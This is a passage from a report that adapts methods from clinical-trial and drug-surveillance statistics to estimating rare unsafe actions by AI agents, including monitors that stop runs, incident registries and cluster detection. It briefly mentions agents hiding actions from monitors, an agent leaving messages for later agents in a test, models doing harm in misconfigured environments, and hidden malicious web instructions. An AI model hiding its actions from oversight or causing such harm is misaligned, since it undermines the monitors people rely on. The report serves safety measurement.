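The forecast relies entirely on differences in risk between queries. If every query had a risk of 1 in 1,000, the worst of 90,000 would be no riskier than the worst of 900, and the line would be flat. One response per query could not distinguish this case from one in which a few queries carry all the risk, so the forecast depends on an accurate estimate of *p* for each query. This requires repeated runs of the same task, even though they add little to the precision of an average rate when the ICC is high.

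Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, with queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. These tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that this sentence would appear at least once across a whole deployment, and those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

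The forecasts come without intervals. Even an efficient estimate of the slope from ten independent points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the example, this error alone would give the 2% forecast a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 7%. If the ten riskiest queries were variants of one template, they would be closer to a single observation, and the interval would be much wider.

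Angell and colleagues fed their own estimates into a similar forecast, and it predicted the worst risks among unseen queries well. But they appear to have split the 7,725 rewrites at random, with 30% for fitting and 70% for testing. Almost every original request would then have rewrites in both sets, so the test shows that the method can predict risks for new wordings of requests already used in fitting. To test it on new requests, they would have to keep all 25 rewrites of each request in the same set.

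### Searching for likely unsafe runs

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes BOA, a system that searches for unsafe runs instead of waiting for them to occur at random. BOA builds a tree of the agent's possible outputs, four tokens at a time. It executes tool calls in a test environment, continues from the results, and drops branches that are much less likely than a typical run. A judge model labels the runs, and the safety score is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe runs.

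The study tested four models on 72 agent tasks, with ten minutes of search per task. Some tasks looked safe for all four models when each always chose its most likely next token. On these tasks, Llama-3.1 (70B) still had an average safety score of only 0.88. Developers can examine the unsafe runs behind such a score, which they could not do with a rate alone.

The score is a much weaker estimate when the rate is low, because the search leaves out some branches. Suppose the search covers runs with 70% of the total probability, and unsafe runs make up 0.01% of that portion. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.007% to 30%. This range is likely to widen as runs get longer, because a long run can unfold in so many ways that each one is very unlikely. BOA also treats the environment's responses as fixed, so it would miss failures that follow an occasional server error.

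What the published scores measure is not entirely clear. The formal definition weights runs by probability, but in the description of the experiments the score is the fraction of explored runs judged safe. Because the search is designed to favour unsafe branches, an unweighted fraction would make agents look more dangerous than they are.

### Bounding the number of responses before a failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the first 1,053 have a 90% chance of all being safe. Their method predicts a number of safe responses for each new prompt, and uses a separate set of prompts to check how often an unsafe response comes earlier than predicted. It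 lowers the predictions until the estimated share of prompts where this happens is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds even if one unsafe response makes the next more likely, because it covers only the first unsafe response. It requires the prompts to be drawn independently from the same population as future prompts. It is also an average over prompts, so if 5% of prompts always produced an unsafe response on the first attempt, the bound could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of prompts overall.

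Large weights weaken the coverage guarantee here too. Fully sampling every prompt, meaning long enough to check its prediction, may take too much compute, so the method samples some prompts for longer and gives them more weight. With 10,000 prompts, all fully sampled, the theorem guarantees coverage of about 85% instead of the intended 90%, at 95% confidence. If some prompts had only a one in ten chance of full sampling, their weights would be 10 and the guarantee would fall to about 65%. Clustered prompts also weaken the guarantee. An evaluator with 10,000 prompts from 500 templates could use one prompt from each template, but the guarantee with 500 fully sampled prompts is only about 70%.

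### Applying the methods to agent runs

No published study has tested any of these methods on runs of hundreds of actions. They all classify each output or run as safe or unsafe, so they estimate something like the share of affected runs, not the total number of unsafe actions.

| Source | Tested on | Failures it can miss | Accounts for variation between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Single responses | Kinds the steered model rarely produces | Only in the added forecast |
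| Yang and colleagues | Texts of up to 50 tokens | Kinds the training signal neglects | No |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short code completions | Kinds the amplified model rarely produces | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Single responses and multiple-choice questions | Those from kinds of query absent from the sample | Yes, but without an interval |
| Lin and colleagues | Runs with tool use | Those in unlikely branches | No |
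| Davidov and colleagues | Single responses | Those from kinds of prompt absent from the sample | Yes, on average over prompts |

Importance sampling extends to agents in principle. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, in which the conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its turns. The probabilities of the tools' responses cancel out because, given the same history and action, they are the same under either model.

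However, the weights become unstable when they are products of many factors. Suppose each action adds an independent random amount to the logarithm of the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 actions, 1,000 affected runs provide as much information as about 370 equally weighted runs. After 1,000 actions, they provide less information than one such run. A single action can contain hundreds of tokens, so the variation would stay that small only if the altered model were very close to the original.

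One way to limit the problem is to use the altered model only until the first unsafe action, then let the original model continue. The weight stops changing at the switch, and the later actions show how the original model behaves after an unsafe action. Multiplying each run's weight by its number of unsafe actions would then make it possible to estimate the total number of unsafe actions as well as the share of runs affected. Angell and colleagues already switch models partway through a response, but they do so after a set number of tokens. Switching would not help with kinds of first unsafe action that the altered model rarely takes.

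Better estimates for individual tasks cannot make up for having too few tasks. Suppose an evaluator knows the exact risk of each of 100 tasks. One has a risk of 1% and the others have a risk of 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 10,000, but as an estimate of the risk on new tasks it has a standard error just as large, because nearly all of the risk comes from one task. If 1% of all tasks are like that one, 37% of samples of 100 tasks would contain none of them, and an evaluator with such a sample would report an average of 1 in a million.

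## How clinical trials analyse repeated adverse events

Drug trials produce the same kind of data as agent evaluations. A patient can have several adverse events (harmful occurrences during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them), just as a run can contain several unsafe actions. Doctors follow some patients longer than others, and runs also vary in length. Death or withdrawal ends a patient's record, much as a monitor can end a run. Statisticians call events that can happen repeatedly recurrent events, and they call an event that prevents any more of them, such as death, a terminal event.

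Agent evaluators have an advantage over trial statisticians because they can restart a saved run from its state before the first incident. Statisticians cannot return a patient to the day before a first heart attack, so they have to use one history per patient to infer what would have happened without it.

### Four summaries of the same ten patients

Suppose a one-year trial gives five patients treatment A and five treatment B. Any death comes at the end of the month shown.

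| Patient | Months with an adverse event | End of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | Month 12 |
| A2 | 2 | Month 12 |
| A3, A4, A5 | None | Month 12 |
| B1 | 4 | Died in month 6 |
| B2 | 5, 7 | Died in month 8 |
| B3 | 9 | Month 12 |
| B4 | None | Died in month 2 |
| B5 | None | Month 12 |

The treatments rank differently depending on the summary.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
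| Share of patients with any event | 40% | 60% | A |
| Exposure-adjusted rate (events per year of follow-up) | 1.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Time to first event: share with one by month 3 | 40% | 0% | B |
| Mean cumulative number of events by month 12 | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |

The exposure-adjusted rate divides all events by all follow-up time, which for B is 4 events in 40 months. The mean cumulative number is the average number of events per patient who started, and its curve over time is called the mean cumulative function. B's mean cumulative number is lower only because three of its patients died and could have no further events, so it is misleading unless the number of deaths is reported with it.

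In most trials, some patients also leave while still alive, or join too late to complete the year, so their records are censored. The mean cumulative number can allow for both censoring and death:

mean number = sum over event times of *S* × *d*/*n*,

where *d* is the number of events at that time, *n* the number of patients under observation, and *S* the probability of still being alive just before it. For B this is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. An analyst who treated the deaths as censoring would leave out *S* and get 1.33, which is higher than A's 1.0. That figure estimates how many events there would have been if nobody had died and the dead patients had carried the same risk as the survivors.

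The same mistake affects estimates of the first event. If deaths count as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate time to an event under censoring, estimates that 75% of B's patients have an event by month 12. The Aalen–Johansen method treats death as a competing outcome and gives the correct 60%.

Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, measured these errors on 186 types of adverse event from 17 trials, with Aalen–Johansen as the benchmark. Kaplan–Meier estimates were on average about 1.2 times the benchmark, and at most five times. Using them moved 14 of 86 events from the regulatory category "common" to "very common". The plain share of patients with an event, by far the most widely used estimate, was within 5% of the benchmark on average but sometimes as low as a third of it, because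 it ignores censoring. The errors did not cancel out in comparisons between two treatments.

### Four regression models

Trial statisticians usually compare treatments with a regression model. One such model, *negative binomial regression*, uses the number of events each patient has and adjusts for length of follow-up. It assumes that each patient has a constant event rate, unaffected by earlier events, and it does not use the timing of events.

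The *Andersen–Gill model* uses the timing of each event. *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data* found it in 152 of 301 papers, more than any other method. The model extends the Cox model, which estimates the ratio of two groups' hazards, by counting patients as still at risk after each event. Its basic form assumes that a patient's risk is the same whether or not they have already had an event. A robust variance treats each patient's whole history as one observation, so the confidence interval doesn't rely on that assumption.

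*Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to a trial of early heart-rhythm treatment in 2,789 patients. The estimates were identical, but the robust interval was wider. The trial's original analysis counted only each patient's first event, so it used 565 of the 934 events.

The *Prentice–Williams–Peterson model* allows earlier events to change later risk. It gives first, second and later events separate baseline hazards, and a patient becomes at risk of a second event only after having a first. *Left-censored recurrent event analysis in epidemiological studies* lists falls, sickness absence and hospital stays for heart failure as cases where the hazard rises with the number of earlier episodes.

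Patients who reach a third event tend to be the most prone to events, so a hazard that rises with each event does not show that one event causes the next. The same was true of the munitions workers' accidents. This selection also makes it harder to compare how treatments affect later events, because randomisation balanced the groups of patients who started the trial, not the subsets who had a first event.

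Like the negative binomial model, *shared frailty models* give each patient a hidden multiplier, called the frailty, and assume that earlier events have no effect on later ones. They also use the timing of events. Any remaining clustering is modelled as differences between patients, so an analyst could mistake a cascade for proneness.

*A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* (Ozga, Kieser and Rauch, 2018) uses simulations to compare the Andersen–Gill and Prentice–Williams–Peterson models. Their results usually agreed closely, but diverged when a treatment's effect depended strongly on when the previous event had happened. In that case, the treatment halved the risk at first, and the average hazard ratio was 0.67 under Andersen–Gill and about 0.8 under the two stratified Prentice–Williams–Peterson versions.

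### How deaths distort the comparison

In their usual form, all four models treat death as unrelated to the patient's risk of further events. Suppose half the patients have events at a rate of four a year and die after three months, while the other half have one event a year and survive. The observed rate falls from 2.5 to 1 a year after month three, although no patient's risk has changed. A drug that kept the first group alive would appear to cause more adverse events.

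Even when death is unrelated to a patient's risk, these models compare event rates among patients still alive. For the ten patients above, the Andersen–Gill hazard ratio for B against A is about 1.14, while the ratio of their mean cumulative numbers is 0.80. Both are correct, but the second compares the average number of events per patient, including patients who died.

A joint frailty model links adverse events and death by letting the same multiplier affect both. Duoerkongjiang and colleagues warn that this model can be difficult to fit with few events. The Ghosh–Lin model instead compares the mean cumulative number of events directly, counting none after death. *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events* (2026) points out that this kind of model needs no assumption about how events depend on each other or on death. A third option is the while-alive rate, the mean number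 of events divided by the mean time alive. For treatment B that is 0.8 events in 8 months, or 1.2 a year.

Counting death as one more event in the same total is simpler but can hide a treatment's effect on death. In one of Ozga and colleagues' scenarios, a treatment cut the hazard of heart attacks by 30% and raised the hazard of death by 50%. The combined hazard ratio was 0.72, which looks like a clear benefit.

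### A simulation of recurrent adverse events

In *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events*, Patson, Mukaka and colleagues (2022) tested how well frailty models recover the differences between patients. They simulated 1,000 trials in each of 18 scenarios. Each trial had 300 or 500 patients, with up to four adverse events per patient and at most a year of follow-up. The frailty variance was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the treatment's effect was constant, growing or fading.

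A simulation study compared a standard frailty model, which assumes a constant treatment effect, with two flexible models that let the effect change over time. The standard model's 95% interval for the frailty variance missed the true value in 3% to 7% of simulated trials, close to the intended 5%. The simpler flexible model's interval missed it in up to 41% of trials, and the other's in up to 32%. All three models underestimated the variance on average in every scenario. With more patients, the flexible models' intervals missed the true value more often, because they narrowed around an estimate that was too low.

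The flexible models gave nearly unbiased estimates of the treatment effect. The standard model's hazard ratio was off by at most about 4%, and its overall error was usually smaller than theirs because its estimates varied less. Every scenario included a real treatment effect, so the study does not give a false positive rate.

The comparison favoured the standard model because Patson and colleagues generated the data with the same form of baseline hazard that the standard model assumes. In the simulated data, events never raised the risk of later events, and patients never dropped out because of their risk. The results therefore don't show how frailty models would perform on agent runs where one incident makes others more likely, or where a monitor stops risky runs.

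Patson and colleagues also fitted the models to a trial of two malaria drugs in 600 pregnant women, of whom 474 had at least one adverse event. There were 895 events with chloroquine and 650 with the other drug. Estimates of the frailty variance ranged from 0.03 to 0.64, depending on the model. An evaluator who reports how much agent runs differ in risk should expect the estimate to depend on the statistical model too, and should fit more than one.

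### Overdispersion and trial size in COPD

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lung disease with flare-ups called exacerbations. Some patients have several a year and others none, so counts are overdispersed. Law, Sweeting and colleagues (2016), in *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates*, estimated the overdispersion φ at 0.98 in a trial of the antibiotic erythromycin, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 1.87. They give the number of patients needed in each group as

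*n* = (*z*/ln *R*)² × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 2φ),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected exacerbations per patient in the two groups and *R* is their ratio. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, *z* is 1.28 + 1.96 = 3.24. With two exacerbations a year on placebo and a drug that prevents 30% of them, a one-year trial needs the following numbers.

| Overdispersion φ | Patients in both groups |
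|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 202 |
| 0.5 | 366 |
| 0.98 | 526 |
| 1.87 | 820 |

If φ is 0.98, a trial with 202 patients has only a 52% chance of detecting the drug's effect. Analysing the results with a Poisson model would add a second error, because about 25% of trials of a drug with no effect would then show a significant difference, instead of 5%.

Longer follow-up reduces only the first two terms in the brackets. With φ at 0.98, the trial would need at least 324 patients however long it lasted. Likewise, if each agent run keeps its own level of risk, making runs longer cannot replace adding more runs.

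Planning is harder because the placebo rate and φ are both uncertain. Andreas, Röver and colleagues (2019), in *Decline of COPD exacerbations in clinical trials over two decades*, combined 55 placebo groups and found that exacerbation rates had halved per decade. They found few published values of φ, and in some papers its definition was unclear. If the placebo rate in the example fell to one a year, the trial would need 726 patients, and with 526 its chance of success would drop from 90% to 79%. Evaluators who plan a test of a new agent from its predecessor's incident rate also risk making the test too small if the new agent's rate is lower.

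COPD researchers also need a rule for when one exacerbation ends and another begins. *Step up to triple therapy versus switch to dual bronchodilator therapy* counts two exacerbations as separate only if at least seven days pass between them. Law and colleagues add that recovery time should not count as time at risk, because a patient cannot start a new exacerbation before recovering from the last. Excluding recovery time changed the estimated rate ratio for erythromycin from 0.61 to 0.54. Similarly, if an agent leaves a private file publicly readable for 40 actions, an evaluator would count one incident and exclude those 40 actions from the time at risk of exposing that file again.

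### A log of agent runs with a monitor

This invented example uses a log of 1,000 agent runs, each limited to 100 actions. A monitor can stop a run early, and reviewers later read every run in full.

| Runs | Unsafe actions | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| 770 | None | Reached action 100 |
| 200 | None | Monitor stopped it at action 20 (false alarm) |
| 20 | At action 40 | Monitor stopped it immediately |
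| 10 | At actions 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 | Reached action 100 unnoticed |

The analysis depends on why each run ended. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* treats a monitor stopping a run as a competing event, like death in a trial, and reaching a fixed action limit as censoring. A monitor that only observes causes neither, but it will undercount incidents if the agent hides its actions from it. Of the 102 agent evaluations in that review, 79 did not distinguish runs that used up their budget from failures, so readers cannot work out which runs were still at risk at each step.

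| Safety question | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs will be affected with this monitor in place? | Aalen–Johansen | 3.0% |
| How many unsafe actions will there be per run started? | Mean cumulative number | 0.070 |
| How often does the agent act unsafely while running? | Exposure-adjusted rate | 8.5 per 10,000 actions |
| How many runs would be affected without the false alarms? | Kaplan–Meier | 3.75% |
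| How many unsafe actions would there be per run without the monitor? | First unsafe actions, plus what follows each | About 0.19 |

The Kaplan–Meier figure is valid only if the false alarms were unrelated to risk. If the monitor reacted to early signs of trouble, the 200 runs it stopped would have been more dangerous than the rest, and the true figure would be higher.

The last estimate is the least certain. Treating every stop as censoring gives 0.089 unsafe actions per run, which is too low because the monitor removes runs just as they become dangerous. Multiplying the 3.75% by the five unsafe actions in each run that the monitor missed gives 0.19, but this assumes that the 20 stopped runs would have continued in the same way as the 10 missed ones. Letting the stopped runs continue in isolation would test this assumption.

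In this log, the hazard is 0.036% per action before a run's first unsafe action and 8% afterwards (40 unsafe actions in the 500 that followed a first one). A Prentice–Williams–Peterson model would show this 220-fold jump, while basic Andersen–Gill and negative binomial models would give one average rate. In a shared frailty model, the jump would arise because some runs are riskier from the start. Replays could test whether that is the right explanation or whether the first unsafe action itself raises the risk of more.

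The robust variance treats each patient as one observation. Treating each run the same way gives the mean of 0.070 a margin of ±0.032, compared with ±0.016 if all 70 unsafe actions were independent.

Comparing agent versions requires the same care as comparing treatments A and B. Suppose a new version is exactly as risky as the old one, but false alarms stop 600 of its runs at action 20, compared with 200 for the old version. Then only 1.5% of its runs would be affected, with 0.035 unsafe actions per run, so it would look twice as safe. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would still be 3.75%, and readers could tell from the number of runs stopped early why the new version looked safer.

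## How drug surveillance handles clustered reports

A clinical trial follows a known number of patients, but trials are too small to detect very rare harms and often exclude vulnerable patients. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Much of this work relies on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, held 44 million reports in January 2026 (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*).

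Spontaneous reports have no reliable denominator. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that many events go unreported, and that the databases contain little information on how many people took each drug and include no untreated people for comparison. Two hundred reports of liver failure could come from a drug's 10,000 users or 10 million.

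Collections of AI incidents have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events. A generative AI system acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share depends on how the records were collected and does not measure the risk in deployment. Most research demonstrations harm nobody, so adding more of them to the registry would lower the share without making any agent safer.

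### Comparing the mix of reports

Disproportionality analysis does not need the missing denominator because it tests whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This invented table has 50,000 reports.

| | Drug A | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 20 | 180 |
| Other events | 980 | 48,820 |

The odds that a report concerns liver failure are 20 to 980 for drug A and 180 to 48,820 for the other drugs. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 5.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/180 + 1/980 + 1/48,820), or 0.24, so the 95% interval is 3.5 to 8.8.

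Under-reporting cancels out if it affects all of a drug's events equally. If doctors reported only a tenth as many events for drug A, both numbers in its column would shrink tenfold and the ratio would stay at 5.5. But if a news story prompted doctors to report liver failure on drug A in particular, the ratio would rise even if the drug were harmless.

For agents, the columns could be model versions and the rows kinds of incident, such as deleted data or leaked passwords. A developer would distort the ratio by describing deception in special detail, but not by publishing more about all its incidents. The method also can't detect a new version that causes, say, ten times as many incidents of every kind, because its mix of reports would be unchanged.

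The interval assumes that the 20 reports are independent. If 16 of them describe the same patient, only five cases remain. The ratio falls to 1.4, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.4, and the apparent signal disappears.

### Searching tables with many zeros

A real database has thousands of drugs and events. For each pair, analysts compare the observed number of reports *O* with the expected number *E*, which is the event's total times the drug's total divided by all reports. In the table above, *E* is 200 × 1,000/50,000, or 4. If counts are Poisson and *O* exceeds *E*, the log-likelihood ratio for the pair is

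*O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*),

which is 16.2 for 20 reports against an expected 4.

With thousands of pairs, some will have a high value by chance. The likelihood-ratio test therefore compares the highest value in the table with the highest values in thousands of simulated tables that have no real associations. This limits the chance of even one false signal in the table to 5%.

Many cells are zero because the drug and event cannot occur together, as with an oral medicine and an injection-site reaction (an example from Tan and colleagues). In 2017, Huang and colleagues adapted the test to these structural zeros by replacing the Poisson model with the zero-inflated Poisson model described earlier for circuit boards. *Likelihood Ratio Test-Based Drug Safety Assessment using R Package pvLRT* (Chakraborty, Markatou and Ball, 2023) describes a later version that keeps the same formula for each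 pair but simulates tables with extra zeros, which changes how high a value chance alone would produce.

In a small table of statins (a group of cholesterol drugs) and 46 kinds of event, the model flagged the same 110 drug-event pairs with and without the correction. In the full table of 6,039 events, the zero-inflated model fitted much better. It also fitted better for contrast agents used in medical scans, where 42% to 99% of each drug's cells were zero.

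The contrast agents also show that a strong signal can mislead. The two strongest pairs linked one agent, gadopentetate, with its deposits in the body and with "gadolinium deposition disease". Yet, as Chakraborty and colleagues note, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that retained contrast agents had caused no adverse events.

Structural zeros are easier to identify in agent data because, for example, an agent without an email tool cannot send a confidential email. *A spatial scan statistic for zero-inflated Poisson process* (2013) shows that, for a related test, analysts who know where the structural zeros are can remove those cells and use the ordinary method.

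Zero inflation does not correct for clustered reports. A zero-inflated Poisson model still treats the reports in a possible pair as independent, so 16 reports of one patient would look like strong evidence. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes a zero-inflated negative binomial method that also handles overdispersion by letting the strength of the association vary between drugs. This method would still count the 16 reports separately.

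Very small expected counts can also inflate the ratio of observed to expected reports. One report against an expected 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. Tan and colleagues show that a Bayesian model with a prior mean of 1 can reduce this estimate to 2.9. Estimates from a registry with only one or two reports of most kinds of agent incident would need similar caution.

### Comparing each person with themselves

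People who get a vaccine may differ from those who do not, for example in age or underlying illness. The self-controlled case series, which Farrington introduced in 1995, avoids this problem by comparing different periods in the same person's life. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the method needs data only from people who had the event. Any constant trait of a person, including proneness to the event, cancels out.

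Suppose researchers follow 100 people with seizures for 365 days each, and treat the 28 days after vaccination as the risk period. If 30 people had their seizure in that period and 70 at other times, the relative incidence is

(30/28)/(70/337) = 5.2.

*Postmarketing active surveillance of myocarditis and pericarditis following vaccination* applied this method to heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in Italians aged 12 to 39. Among about 2.9 million people who received an mRNA vaccine, 441 developed the condition during the study, 114 of them within 21 days of a dose. In the first week after a second dose, the relative incidence was 7.6 for Moderna's vaccine (95% interval 3.3 to 17.7) and 3.4 for Pfizer and BioNTech's (2.0 to 5.7).

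*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* lists three assumptions behind the method:

- one event does not change the chance of another
- an event does not change later exposure
- an event does not end the observation period

Clustering violates the first assumption. Suppose a vaccine has no effect, and 8 of 100 people have their first seizure in the risk period. The relative incidence is (8/28)/(92/337), or 1.05. If one of the eight has 20 seizures in that period, counting every seizure makes the vaccine look dangerous. The count rises to 27 and the relative incidence to 3.5, with an apparent 95% interval of 2.3 to 5.4.

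The usual remedy for clustered events is to analyse only each person's first event, which is valid when the event is rare. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives heart attacks as an example. For conditions such as migraine, where attacks cluster into independent episodes, it describes the alternative of keeping the first attack of each episode. Both remedies discard information about how clusters grow, so they suit questions about what starts a cluster.

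For agents, the "person" could be a customer's deployment, and the risk period could be the first two weeks after it switches to a new model version. Customers with dangerous tasks would then be compared with themselves, which works as long as their tasks stay much the same. Customers should also switch on different dates. Otherwise, a new attack technique that appeared in the same two weeks would look like an effect of the new model.

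The second assumption is also a problem, because a customer may return to the old version after an agent deletes their database. The Italian researchers had the same problem, because heart inflammation after one dose can rule out the next, so they used an adapted form of the method. Within a single run, the third assumption fails whenever a monitor stops the agent at its first unsafe action.

### Finding duplicate reports

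The same patient's reaction can be counted twice if a hospital and a manufacturer both report it, or if a follow-up report arrives without a link to the original. Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, found that duplicates made up about 2.5% of the VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 that contained enough information to check. The share is much higher in some sets of reports. Of 141 reports to the FDA of low platelet counts after taking quinine, 28 (20%) were duplicates.

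VigiBase's matching software scores how similar two reports are. A match on a rare drug adds more to the score than a match on paracetamol, because chance matches on paracetamol are common. When Barrett and colleagues tested a new version, 92% of the vaccine pairs it flagged were real duplicates, and it found 80% to 85% of known duplicates in the test sets. Only 54% of the drug pairs it flagged were real duplicates, so deleting one report from every flagged pair would also remove many real cases. Vaccination campaigns can also produce similar reports about different patients, because many people of the same age get the same vaccine on the same day.

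Agent incident reports need the same distinction. If a customer, the developer and an outside evaluator all report one run, two of the three reports are duplicates. But when one flaw causes ten runs to delete files, each of the ten reports describes separate damage, even if they look almost identical. An analyst should keep all ten and link them to the flaw, so that a registry can count both runs and flaws. If every report included the run's unique number, analysts could identify duplicates far more reliably than by comparing the text.

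### Investigating clusters by batch and clinic

The WHO's *Global manual on surveillance of adverse events following immunization* (2014) defines a cluster as two or more cases of the same or similar events that are related in time, place or vaccine. Investigators first write a case definition and search for every case that meets it, including among unvaccinated people, then look for what the cases share. The table pairs each of the manual's main patterns with an agent counterpart.

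| Pattern | Likely explanation for a vaccine | Agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| All cases come from one clinic | Error at the clinic | Faulty environment or settings at one customer |
| All cases had the same batch, and nobody else is ill | Problem with the batch or vaccine | Problem with one model version |
| Unvaccinated people fall ill at the same rate | Coincidence | Other models fail as often on the same tasks |
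| A known reaction becomes more common | Error or quality problem | A known failure becomes more common after an update |

In 1997, 21 of 70 infants died after staff mistakenly injected insulin instead of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The staff kept both in similar vials in the same refrigerator. The 30% death rate is not evidence about the vaccine, and the risk at other clinics depends on how often such mix-ups occur.

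Some clusters form when symptoms spread from person to person. On the first day of a school vaccination campaign in 2004, 44 children went to hospital with rapid breathing or vomiting, and investigators attributed more than 90% of the cases to anxiety. WHO warns that anxiety can spread through a group when one person faints. A similar cascade occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where one agent left messages for later agents.

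Anthropic's incidents, which shared one partner's misconfigured environments, match the clinic pattern, but the environments were only part of the cause. Insulin would harm any infant, whereas a misconfigured environment only gives an agent the opportunity to do harm, and in Anthropic's simulated replication some models did harm far more often than others. Investigators of agent incidents should therefore rerun the same environment with other models and the same model in other environments, a kind of test that vaccine investigators cannot run safely.

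WHO also insists on comparing rates instead of numbers of reports, using the number of doses given from each batch as the denominator. For agents, the denominator would be the number of runs by each model version in each environment.

### Testing whether a concentration is due to chance

Before investigating, analysts may want to know whether a group of cases is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a company has 12 affected runs in a year, three of them within seven days. If the runs are independent and traffic is steady, the chance of three or more in a week chosen in advance is 0.14%. But the company noticed that week because it had three runs, so the relevant figure is the chance that some seven-day period in the year contains at least three, which is nearly one in five.

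A scan statistic accounts for this search. The analyst slides a window across the year, calculates a likelihood ratio at each position and keeps the highest. The analyst then simulates many years with the same number of incidents scattered at random, to see how high the maximum would be by chance. If the real maximum ranks tenth among 1,000 maxima, 999 of them simulated, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The same method works for areas on a map.

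*A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* applies the idea to a hierarchy of adverse events, so analysts can search for an excess without choosing in advance how broadly to group diagnoses. A hierarchy for agents might divide file operations into reading, copying and deleting, then divide deleting into deletions of ordinary files and deletions of databases.

The simulated years must follow the agent's traffic, since busy weeks have more incidents even when the rate is constant. The analyst should also scan for clusters of affected runs instead of unsafe actions. Otherwise any long cascade would produce a significant cluster at the time of its run, which would add no information beyond what reading the run shows.

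### Monitoring reports as they arrive

Safety teams that check data as they arrive need a test that allows for repeated looks, as do evaluators who may stop early. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, allows continuous checking. After each event, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio given above using the expected count so far, and it raises an alarm when the ratio crosses a fixed threshold. US vaccine researchers have used it to monitor new childhood vaccines. *Implementing near real time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research* tried it on British health records, using seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a known effect that the system should detect.

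Suppose a company expects 1 affected run in 10,000 and plans to monitor 100,000 runs, so the expected total is 10. A threshold of 3.47 keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. After 5,000 runs, the expected count is 0.5. If four runs have been affected by then, the log-likelihood ratio is 4 ln(4/0.5) − 3.5, or 4.8, which exceeds the threshold, so the test raises an alarm.

This threshold assumes independent incidents. If affected runs arrive in pairs, with the average rate still at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If they arrive in groups of five, it is about 35%. Some vaccine teams require at least two or three events before an alarm, but a single group of five would meet that requirement.

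The company could count each group once and compare the total with a baseline for groups. It could also set the alarm threshold by simulating from past incidents while preserving their clustering. Both approaches need enough history to show how incidents normally cluster, which a new kind of agent lacks. An alarm caused by one group of five isn't good evidence that the average rate has risen, but the group may still reveal a flaw that needs fixing.

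### Proposals for AI incidents

Several recent proposals borrow the reporting system from medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and notes that the term often refers to medical systems such as the FDA's. It recommends that both developers and users report, and describes such a system as a critical first step towards using data to judge regulation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on what investigators need to know. It divides the causes of incidents into those in the system, such as its training data; those in its context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and the agent's own errors of understanding.

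AI incident reports still have no common format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act but finds no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. No published proposal appears to apply disproportionality analysis, the self-controlled case series or the maximised sequential test to AI incidents.

Cluster investigation is the easiest tool to adopt, because it works with a handful of cases and agents can be rerun. A developer that logs every run could also use sequential monitoring. Disproportionality analysis has no real counterpart for agents yet, because it needs a large database and a shared vocabulary such as MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. The Agent Incident Registry labels each event's mechanism and outcome, but if its 487 records were spread over 20 kinds of incident and ten models, there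 would be an average of about 2.4 records for each combination of incident and model.

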